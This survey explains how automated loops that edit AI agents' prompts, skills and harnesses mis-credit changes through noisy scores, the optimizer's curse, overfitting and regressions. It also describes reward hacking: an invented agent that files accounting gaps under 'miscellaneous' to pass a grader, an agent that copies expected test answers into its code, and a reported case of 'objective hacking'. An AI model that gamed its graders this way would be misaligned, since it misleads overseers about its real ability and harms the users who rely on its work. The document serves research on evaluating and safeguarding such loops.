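# Reward hacking and overfitting in the automated improvement of AI agents: how gains are credited, and how regressions and gamed scores are detected

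## How an automated loop changes an agent and decides what to keep

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or look things up. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what the model receives at each step and what happens to its output. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write an agent as A = (M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. Engineers have mostly improved H by hand, reading through failures and adjusting a few designs at a time. Automated loops now do the same work. A program proposes a change to the harness, runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

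A changed agent can score higher without being better. The score may have risen by chance, or it may be an average that hides tasks on which the agent got worse. The change may suit only the tasks that the loop used, which is overfitting, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring, which is reward hacking. In all of these cases, the loop gives the change undeserved credit and builds the next version on it.

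### What the loop edits

An artifact is a lasting part of an agent that a person or program can edit without retraining the model. The simplest artifact is a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. A skill is a document of procedures for one kind of job. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a skill is a single file of roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A memory holds notes from earlier tasks. Harness code is the most powerful artifact to edit because it controls all the others. The candidate harnesses in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) are Python programs of about 100 to 1,000 lines.

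*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts edits of this kind with retraining the model. Edits are usually faster and easier to undo, while retraining is slower but consolidates what the system has learned. For agents that write software, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) centres on a further distinction between changing a program and changing the agent. Repairing a faulty program changes the agent only if it retains something from the repair and uses it later, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the agent has improved.

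### One edit on its way through the loop

Lee and colleagues describe a small edit made while their system was improving an agent for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. The incumbent is the version of the agent currently in use, and a candidate is a changed version that may replace it.

The proposer writes the candidates. In this system it is a coding agent that can read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version, and it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. It found in the logs that six candidates in a row had scored below the starting version, and that each had changed the prompt, the procedure for finishing a task, or the handling of terminal output. It concluded that the next candidate should add something and leave everything else unchanged.

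The proposer wrote about 80 lines of code that run one shell command before the first call to the model. The command lists the working directory, the files in the task folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The harness pastes this list into the opening prompt. The proposer predicted that this would save three to five turns that the agent would otherwise spend looking around. It also gave the command a 15-second limit so that a failure would not stop the agent.

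Next the loop ran the candidate on the tasks. A grader, the program that scores an agent's work, marked each attempt as a pass or a failure. The candidate's score was the average of these results, and it was the best of the run so far. The system stored the code, logs and score in the folder, and the next proposal combined the new snapshot with an older fix.

Other loops divide the work in much the same way. Wang and colleagues name seven operations: *select* a version to start from, *rollout* (run it and collect the logs), *analyze* the logs, *mutate* the artifact, *validate* the result with an optional check, *gate* it, and *record* the outcome. The gate is the acceptance rule, which decides from the evaluation results whether a candidate gets in. Zhou and colleagues reduce the whole cycle to two lines. With A_t for the agent at round t, τ_t for the log of its actions and f_t for the feedback,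 an update mechanism U proposes

Ã_{t+1} = U(A_t, τ_t, f_t),

and then A_{t+1} equals Ã_{t+1} if the loop accepts the candidate, and A_t if it does not.

The formula does not specify when a candidate is accepted. In Yang and colleagues' SkillOpt, the proposer may add, delete or replace passages of the skill document, up to a fixed number of edits per step. The loop then runs the candidate on tasks set aside for this purpose and accepts it only if it scores higher than the current version, so a tie is rejected. SkillOpt also stores the rejected edits, with the drop in score that each caused, and shows them to the proposer so that it does not try them again. Meta-Harness has no such acceptance test. It keeps every working candidate and, at the end, returns those that no other candidate beats on every measure, such as accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read.

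### From proof to benchmark score

The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace it through the statistician I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines designing better successors, and EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. EURISKO could generate changes, but it depended heavily on its user to interpret its output and throw out the bad rules.

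Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Its initial program has one part that interacts with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and its utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. The proof searcher works systematically through pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof, looking for a proof that carrying out the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds one, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

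In the theorem, "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing the search, and so includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative, which is why Schmidhuber can call the change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some such improvements will always exist, and a real machine with limited time will miss many more.

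For agents built on language models, proving in advance that a change will help is impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool that seems useful to a coding agent but may confuse it in a setup the tool wasn't tuned for. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), doesn't require a proof and instead runs the changed agent on a benchmark.

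DGM starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round goes as follows.

1. The system draws one or more parents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
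4. The child attempts benchmark tasks and receives a score.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

A child does not have to beat its parent to enter. The score does its work in the draw for parents. An agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its share of all the weights. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system draws the weaker agent nearly three times as often. Zhang and colleagues want this, because a mediocre version may turn out to be a stepping stone to a good one. It also means that DGM rarely makes a final mistake about a version, although an inflated score still does some harm: it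 gives an agent more descendants than it deserves.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses a simpler design. Its system also stores old versions, but the best one so far always writes the next. Versions are ranked by a utility that gives half the weight to the benchmark score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed. The cost component falls to zero at $10 per problem, and the speed component at 300 seconds. With invented numbers, a version that scores 0.6 on the benchmark at $2 and 120 seconds per problem gets 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65. A version that scores only 0.5, but at $1 and 60 seconds, gets 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.20 = 0.675 and ranks higher. Whoever writes the formula therefore decides what counts as an improvement and what the loop optimizes.

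### What a proposal costs and what a score costs

Proposing a change can take as little as one call to a language model, which reads some logs and returns an edited paragraph. To score the change, the loop has to run the agent on tasks. Wang and colleagues evaluate their initial and final agents on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with eight attempts at each. That is 89 × 8 = 712 full agent runs per version, and each run can take dozens of model calls. If the loop also re-tests the current version for comparison, it needs 1,424 runs.

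The cost depends on the model and the tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, cost $350 with the model they used, or nearly $6 per task. Sixty shorter programming exercises with a cheaper model cost them $5. 712 runs would cost roughly $4,150 at the first rate and $60 at the second.

Proposing a change can be slow, and Robeyns and colleagues report that their agent may take an hour to write one new version of itself. But a loop also has to evaluate every candidate, and Lee and colleagues call evaluation the main computational bottleneck.

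Designers of loops respond by running fewer tests. On SWE-bench, DGM first tests each child on 10 tasks and gives it another 50 only if it shows that it can still edit code. A child is tested on 200 tasks in total if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Even with this sensible rationing, a full DGM run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000. Many loops cut testing further by trying each task only once, which gives them far too few runs to detect a small gain.

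### True quality, observed score and the division of tasks

Run the same agent twice on the same tasks and it will usually get two different scores, because language models choose their words partly at random and a small difference early on can send a long task down another path. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, therefore separate two quantities. The observed score Ŷ(A) is what one evaluation of version A returns. The true quality Y(A) is the average that A would get over unlimited repeated evaluations. The two differ by the evaluation noise ε, which is zero on average:

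Ŷ(A) = Y(A) + ε.

Ideally, a loop should accept a candidate exactly when its true quality exceeds that of the incumbent. Because the loop has only observed scores to compare, it can accept a candidate that is not truly better, which is called a false acceptance.

The choice of tasks to average over also matters. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) targets the expected reward over the tasks that users bring, and counts adopting a change as reliable only if the change raises that expected reward. A loop can't run those tasks in advance, so it uses a sample, which has to serve several purposes.

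The usual remedy is to divide the tasks into three sets. Search tasks (often called "training tasks") supply the logs that the proposer learns from. Validation tasks determine which candidates the loop accepts. Test tasks are not used until the search is over, and they provide the score that researchers report. SkillOpt follows this scheme. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a useful extension, which evaluates all the candidates, including the rejected ones, on unseen tasks after each decision to check how well the acceptance rule works.

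"Held-out" can mean different things in this literature. Validation tasks are held out from the proposer, but they still determine which versions survive, so a version can come to fit them even though the proposer never sees them. Only the test tasks are new to the whole process. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a loop uses related tasks to build, select and report, familiarity with the evaluator can be mistaken for general progress. For Terminal-Bench 2, however, Lee and colleagues searched and reported on the same 89 tasks, arguing that the benchmark was too small and too expensive to split. They checked the resulting code for traces of specific tasks.

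A programming task often comes with tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. These tests can also be divided into visible and hidden ones. Visible tests are those that the agent or the proposer can see while it works; the grader may hold back others and use them only for the final mark. This separation can be incomplete too. In DGM, the working agent never sees the official SWE-bench tests, but the model that suggests improvements does, so the content of a hidden test could reach the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and the modified agents for signs of memorised tests and found none.

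### Four ways to credit the wrong change

Imagine an agent that does the accounts of a small firm, and a loop that tries to improve it.

A loop can accept a useless change by luck. Suppose it has 50 practice tasks, and the agent has a 60% chance of solving each one. The proposer rewords a heading in the prompt, which has no effect on performance. The incumbent solved 29 tasks when the loop scored it, and the candidate solves 33, so the loop accepts the candidate. A second evaluation could easily have reversed the order. *SAGE* (2026) connects this problem to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several noisy scores to overstate how good that version is.

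Now the proposer adds a rule to convert every amount to euros. Six tasks with foreign invoices that used to fail now succeed every time, but three payroll tasks that used to succeed now fail every time, because the staff are paid in dollars. The total rises by three, so the loop accepts the change. The gain is not due to chance, but the firm can no longer pay its staff correctly. When a change makes an agent lose an ability it had before, the loss is called a regression. An acceptance rule based only on the total treats six wins and three losses the same as three wins and no losses.

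Suppose all the practice invoices come from suppliers who write the day before the month. The proposer adds the rule "the first number in a date is always the day", and the score rises, again not by luck. Then invoices arrive from an American supplier, who writes the month first, and the agent misreads the dates. The agent has overfitted, meaning that it improved on the tasks used for the search but the improvement does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. More repeats on the old invoices would only have strengthened the evidence for the rule.

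Finally, the grader checks whether the books balance by comparing two totals. The proposer writes a skill that tells the agent to enter any difference under "miscellaneous". Every set of books now balances, but the accounts are worthless. This is an evaluation shortcut, a behaviour that the grader rewards although it does not serve the purpose of the task. Reward hacking means raising the score in this way, without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Neither the proposer nor the agent has to intend to cheat, since a loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep a shortcut found by chance. Zhang and colleagues found a case in a side experiment with DGM and called it objective hacking.

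The shortcut would pass checks that catch the other faults. It works on every repeat, so it raises even the "true quality", which is an average of the grader's own scores. It doesn't make the agent fail any task it used to pass, and it works just as well on next year's books. Only a different grader, or a person who opens the ledger, would find it. The categories can overlap. For example, an agent that copies the expected answers of its visible tests into its code has both overfitted to those tests and hacked the reward.

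## Why noisy scores make lucky changes look like improvements

Evaluation noise makes the score of a single version vary, but it is not the only reason why two results from an improvement loop can differ. When the whole loop runs twice from the same starting point, it ends with two different versions, and one is usually better than the other. Zeng and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the variance of an observed score Ŷ into two parts:

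Var(Ŷ) = σ² + τ².

The term σ² is the variance of the evaluation noise, averaged over the versions the loop might produce. The term τ² is the run-to-run variance, meaning the variance in the final version's true quality when the whole improvement process is repeated.

One can estimate σ² and τ² by running the loop R times and evaluating each of the R final versions M times. The average variance of the scores within each version estimates σ². The variance of the R mean scores estimates τ² + σ²/M, because averaging M evaluations leaves some noise in each mean, so subtracting σ²/M gives an estimate of τ².

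A comparison between a candidate and the incumbent involves two fixed versions, so only σ² matters, and more evaluations will reduce it. Comparing two loop designs involves both terms, because each run of a loop produces a new version, and re-testing that version doesn't show how the next run would have turned out.

### What one evaluation can resolve

Suppose a loop runs an agent once on each of 40 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The agent will score at most 40% or at least 60% more than a quarter of the time.

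Now the proposer writes a candidate that is truly 3 points better. If the loop scores the two versions independently, the noise in both scores gives their difference a standard deviation of √2 × 7.9 = 11.2 points, nearly four times the gain. If a coin toss settles ties, this candidate comes out ahead about 61% of the time, and one that is truly 3 points worse does so about 39% of the time.

Repeats help, but slowly. Zeng and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of repetitions N that each side of a comparison needs:

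N ≥ 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²).

Δ is the true difference. The first z is 1.96 if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and the second is 0.84 if it should detect a real difference 80% of the time. For two fixed versions τ² is zero, so the example gives 2 × (2.80 / 3)² × 62.5, or about 109 evaluations and nearly 4,400 task runs per version. At the SWE-bench price of nearly $6 per task, testing each version well enough to detect a 3-point gain would cost roughly $25,000.

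The example overstates the noise, because real tasks differ in difficulty, and a task that the agent always passes or always fails adds no noise when it is run again. On the 53 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues kept for testing, one starting agent scored 56% on average. The coin-toss formula gives noise of 6.8 points for that agent, but the measured value was 4.1. Noise is still hard to eliminate entirely. Even when a model's temperature is set to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word, repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks diverge (*DarwinX*, 2026).

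Repeats also do nothing about the choice of tasks: the 40 in the sample may happen to suit one version.

### The optimizer's curse

Many loops write several candidates and keep the highest scorer, which adds a bias on top of the noise. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem for business decisions, where a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate will be too high on average, because picking the highest favours options that happened to be overestimated.

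The bias grows with the number of options. With three options of equal value and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, on average. This rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. In the 40-task example, if a proposer wrote ten rewordings that changed nothing, the loop would pick the highest-scoring one and record an average gain of about 1.54 × 7.9 = 12 points.

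Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two steps. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than a. The last expression is the error in b's estimate, which averages zero because which option is b doesn't depend on the estimates. The expression on the left, the winner's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more. The errors don't have to be normal or independent.

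The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true quality, because the best one is then more likely to get the highest score. It is also weaker when the errors in their scores rise and fall together, because an error shared by all the options doesn't change their ranking.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt this theory to loops that edit prompts and other artifacts. Suppose the true quality of the candidates varies with standard deviation s, and each measurement has its own error with standard deviation e. The winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is then its measured lead multiplied by

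s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 3 points and e = 7.9 points, the factor is 9 / 71.5 = 0.126. If a candidate scores 12 points above its group's average, its true score is expected to be about 1.5 points above that average.

The same model can be used to estimate how much repeat runs would help. The figures below are for ten candidates on 40 tasks, with leads measured from the average candidate. A perfect selector would pick a candidate 4.6 points above average.

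| Evaluations per candidate | Noise (points) | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Task runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 1.6 | 400 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 6,400 |

Selecting changes on a single evaluation captures about a third of the available improvement, but the loop records a gain eight times as large as the real one.

The average candidate may also be worse than the incumbent, so a winner that is truly 1.5 points above that average can still be worse than the incumbent. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

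In another experiment, with the design and hypotheses fixed in advance, Hu and Tang measured how far a loop's own score departs from its accuracy on separate questions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. With 16 items in this set, the final selection score exceeded accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries by topic, the selection score of loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on separate questions fell by 0.6. The error came largely from the small sample of items, and re-running does not remove this kind of error.

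GEPA, a published prompt optimizer that rewrites prompts after reflecting on failures, also overestimated its gains because of the winner's curse. With 16 validation items, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, a question classification task, about twice the real gain of 19.2 points. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, almost all of it spurious, since the real gain was 1.2 points.

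But an inflated report does not always mean a bad result. In the simpler loops, enlarging the validation set from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller Qwen model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set. Hu and Tang point out that a smaller set left GEPA more budget to try candidates.

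### Good candidates that selectors miss

Improvement loops often stall on agent benchmarks. This may be because the proposer writes nothing useful, or because the loop fails to recognise useful changes. Zeng and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call the Resolution Hypothesis. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesise that most real improvements in agent artifacts are smaller than this.

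Their study covers seven improvement methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 independent runs of the loops and over 2.1 million test attempts. Four of the methods edit text such as prompts, skills and memories, and the other three, including Meta-Harness, edit the harness.

To examine proposals without any selection, Zeng and colleagues had a proposer write 100 skills from its logs of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, for a total of 16,000 runs. With two hours allowed per attempt, the skills had an average success rate of 49.2%, ranging from 41.9% for the weakest to 57.5% for the strongest.

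The top-scoring skill's 8.3-point lead is weak evidence by itself, because that skill has the highest of a hundred noisy averages. An average over 160 runs has a standard error of up to 4.0 points, so the best of a hundred equally good skills could lead by as much as ten points through luck.

A better test in the same study compares the pool with simulated pools in which all 100 skills are equally good. It uses the same method on the real and simulated pools to estimate how good the best skill is for each task. The estimate was 61.8% for the real pool and 58.4% for the simulated ones. This 3.4-point difference is evidence that some skills really are better than others, but it is modest and depends somewhat on the statistical settings. Under one stricter choice, it shrinks to 2.2 points and the uncertainty bands overlap. The test also allows a different best skill for each task, while most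 loops must settle on one skill for all tasks.

To test selection, Zeng and colleagues built a second pool of 100 skills and ran them on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selector saw the result of one run per skill and task, and the remaining runs measured true quality. The selector picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The acceptance rules of GEPA and of SkillOpt-Lite, a lighter version of SkillOpt, saw two runs and were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the logs did no better. The pool did contain good skills to select, since only about 30% were worse than having no skill.

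This test is probably harder than the choice a typical loop faces. The comparisons appear to be made within single tasks, so a selector often has only one pass or fail result for each skill, and many pairs are tied. A loop that averages over many tasks has more evidence. In the 40-task example above, evaluating two random candidates once each would identify the better one about 62% of the time. That is still poor, but it could produce progress over many rounds, unlike selection that is right only 50% of the time.

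### What happens over many rounds

More direct evidence comes from complete runs. Zeng and colleagues recovered all 119 versions produced by eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite and eight of GEPA with each of two models. During the search, each loop had scored its candidates on 18 Terminal-Bench validation tasks, with one attempt per task. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated the recovered versions on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task.

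The gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points by the loops' own scores, but were between −3.2 and +0.4 points on re-evaluation. Because the tasks were the same, overfitting to them cannot explain the difference, which leaves noise as the explanation. With 18 tasks, each extra pass adds 5.6 points, so the recorded gains amounted to fewer than two extra passes.

The runs also diverged. They all started from the same version, so the run-to-run variance rose from zero to between 4.2 and 24.5 squared points by the last round, depending on the method and model. This is a standard deviation of 2.0 to 4.9 points. Zeng and colleagues compare this to a random walk, in which each round takes a step in a direction determined largely by noise and the next round starts from there. *RRSI* (2026), which describes a loop designed to resist this, also makes the point that chance winners become permanent. Its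 loop first re-runs the unchanged harness, before the search begins, to measure how much the score varies without any changes.

A lucky score can also stall a loop. An ordinary candidate might get an unusually high score, say 80%, and become the incumbent. If the loop keeps that score, later candidates have to beat 80% even though the incumbent isn't that good, so the loop rejects real improvements. Zeng and colleagues saw runs of SkillOpt-Lite stall this way within four rounds.

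They then repeated the experiment with 16 evaluations per candidate instead of one, over 16 independent runs. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best version from any run went from 64.8% to 72.7%. The 3-point rise in the average is the safer figure, because the best of 16 runs is again a selected maximum. For anyone building a loop, this is the study's most useful result. It shows that the proposer's ideas were good enough for further progress once the scores were more reliable, although getting those scores took 16 times as much validation.

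Hu and Tang call this stalling effect lock-in and found signs of it in their own loops. When a change replaced an incumbent that had won a selection on 16 items, the measured gain overstated the real one by 5.2 points on average. Their model, which assumes fresh items each time, predicted 9.7 points. A challenger has to beat a score inflated by the incumbent's earlier luck, which partly offsets the challenger's own luck. Hu and Tang could not establish whether lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements. Drawing a new selection set every round should prevent lock-in, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

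### Comparing one method with another

Researchers who claim that a new loop design beats an old one face the same noise, plus variance between runs of the loop. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 comparisons from the main results of nine papers on agent improvement. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the papers gave a variance estimate for these results, and only six of the comparisons averaged over more than one run of the loop.

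In their own measurements, evaluation noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The run-to-run standard deviation ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. When a method is run once and evaluated once on Terminal-Bench, its score typically has a combined standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The sample-size formula then gives 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1², so detecting the median lead of 3.4 points takes 23 complete runs of each method.

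The table gives the number of runs per method for several true leads. The last column covers the case where each final version is evaluated enough times that only run-to-run variance remains.

| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, many evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
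| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation between runs comes from evaluation noise. Repeating the final evaluation takes little compute and would reduce the runs needed for each method from 23 to 3. On OfficeQA and ALFWorld, about half of the runs would still be needed, because the final versions differ in actual quality. One run of a loop on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, so comparing two methods with 23 runs each would take roughly two billion tokens, not counting the final evaluations.

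A results table based on one run per method often ranks the wrong method first. Zeng and colleagues simulated such tables for the four methods that edit text. The truly best method came first in 51% to 73% of the tables on three of the benchmarks, and in 33% on Terminal-Bench, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

Some reported gains, of 10 to 40 points, are far larger than the noise. The study traced most of the largest to evaluation shortcuts, but a loop can also find a large, real gain. On ALFWorld, two harness methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models because the starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and correcting that one setting helped with most tasks.

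### Agents that learn from their own memories

Some designs have no acceptance step. The agent works through a stream of tasks, writes down lessons after each one, and reads them before later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two such methods on three web-browsing benchmarks. Agent Workflow Memory stores short procedures from successful tasks. ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves the ones that look relevant. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times in each benchmark's usual task order and three times in each of two shuffled orders.

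The agent's scores were already noisy without memory. On the WebArena benchmark's 180 GitLab tasks, its best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart, and adding the ReasoningBank memory method widened the gap to 7.8 points. Across two memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 cases. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because three runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation and both methods share the same baselines.

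Follow-up experiments with ReasoningBank on WebArena's six groups of tasks had mixed results. With six runs instead of three, the spread in scores between runs was still larger with memory than without it in five of the groups. But with two other models, memory increased the spread in only 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so it is not certain that memory generally amplifies noise. Runs differed a lot with every model, with gaps of up to 13.2 points between the best and the worst.

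Ye and colleagues found one way early luck can build up. On WebArena's map tasks, the route planner sometimes failed to load. One agent instead estimated the driving time from the straight-line distance, which it calculated with the haversine formula. The grader marked the answer correct, so the agent saved the trick as a lesson, then retrieved and reused it on later tasks. The trick came back more often when the agent saved it earlier in a run. Whether the agent saved it at all depended on chance events such as a page failing to load.

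Task order affected the success rate more than memory did. In the usual order, adding ReasoningBank's memory raised the agent's WebArena success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%. That gain could easily be noise (p = 0.23 with three runs, and 0.07 for a slightly smaller gain with six). In two shuffled orders, the success rate with memory fell to 49.8% and 50.7%, about 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. The usual order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory solved around 75% of the earliest ones and under 40% after task 150. An agent that gets easy tasks first can collect sound lessons before it needs them, but users' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty.

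This drop appeared in both shuffled orders, so noise alone does not explain it. Bad lessons in the memories caused part of it. For example, the input to the model that wrote the memories did not include the fact that the agent could only use a browser, and the model kept recommending programming interfaces. Giving it more information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss. The effect of order also varies between benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, ReasoningBank did slightly better than the agent without memory in all three orders.

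### Limits of the evidence

The evidence that loops cannot recognise good candidates comes from a single benchmark, Terminal-Bench. Zeng and colleagues used it for both of their skill pools and all their re-evaluated runs, and its scores are the noisiest of their four benchmarks. One model wrote and ran all the skills in the pools. Hu and Tang found inflated scores on quite different tasks, so a quirk of Terminal-Bench is a less likely explanation, but they studied instructions for short question-answering tasks, not agents.

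All of these experiments also kept the model's weights frozen. A method that retrains the model may produce larger changes in behaviour or a different kind of noise. Stronger models might make evaluation easier, although Zeng and colleagues found little evidence of this. Noise fell mainly where a model was close to solving every task, and median noise on Terminal-Bench was 3.5 to 4.0 points for all three models they tested.

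The clearest open case is loops that evolve programs to solve a task directly, such as code for graphics processors or for playing Atari games, which Zeng and colleagues did not test. Researchers have reported steadily accumulating gains from such loops. If a program gives the same output every time, its score on a fixed set of inputs contains no evaluation noise, and a loop can detect even a tiny improvement on those inputs. The choice of inputs can still mislead the loop, as it did in Hu and Tang's experiments, because an exact score on 16 inputs may not hold on others.

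## How a higher average can hide lost abilities

Suppose the current agent, the incumbent, solves 30 of 50 tasks, and a proposer writes two candidates that each solve 33. Comparing each candidate with the incumbent task by task tells the two candidates apart. *SAGE* counts a win when only the candidate succeeds, a loss when only the incumbent succeeds, and a tie when both succeed or both fail.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Change in average | Solved tasks lost |
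|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 | 0 | 47 | +6 points | 0 of 30 |
| Candidate B | 15 | 12 | 23 | +6 points | 12 of 30 |

Candidate B breaks 40% of what the agent could do, and a rule based on the average would accept it even with 14 losses. Rates this high do occur. In *SAGE*'s experiments, an ordinary loop accepted edits that broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the solved tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. Developers who retrain models have the same problem and call such a loss a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) notes that negative flips can occur even when the new model is clearly better on average.

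Candidate B is not always the worse choice. If the 50 tasks are interchangeable puzzles, only the total matters. But according to *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026), gains elsewhere can't make up for a loss when some tasks are safety checks, such as refusing harmful requests, or when the tasks are of different kinds. For example, someone who uses an agent only for payroll doesn't benefit when it learns to handle invoices.

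### Reliability and coverage

The table assumes that an agent either solves a task or doesn't, but many agents solve a task on some runs and fail it on others. With N tasks and k runs of each, let Y be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Wang and colleagues use two measures:

- Reliability (Avg@k) is the share of all N × k runs that succeed.
- Coverage (Pass@k) is the share of the N tasks that the agent solves at least once in k runs.

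An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has 50% reliability and 50% coverage. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task also has 50% reliability, but its expected coverage over eight runs is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%.

Coverage is more useful when someone can check the results and try again, as a programmer with a good test suite can, while reliability matters more when the first attempt counts, as in a bank transfer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats coverage as an optimistic bound and pairs it with a pessimistic one, the share of tasks that the agent solves in all k runs. The two can differ widely. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

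### Sixteen improved agents

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues ran four improvement methods with two harnesses on two benchmarks. They ran each combination once, for 20 rounds, which gave sixteen final agents. AHE and HyperAgents focus on re-engineering the agent's implementation, while A-Evolve and GEPA turn experience from earlier tasks into reusable changes. The methods could edit the source code of the MiniSWE harness, but only the outer layer of OpenAI's Codex, such as its prompts, skills and settings. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, a set of 97 bank customer-service tasks. All agents used GPT-5.4, and each starting and final agent attempted every task eight times.

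Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and coverage in ten. Every final agent solved some tasks that its starting agent had failed in all eight runs, but also failed all eight runs of some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once. For example, HyperAgents with MiniSWE raised reliability on τ³-Banking from 27.4% to 32.6%, while gaining 13 tasks and losing ten. Reliability and coverage moved in opposite directions in four cases. With Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, HyperAgents raised reliability by 2.7 points and lowered coverage by 3.4 points.

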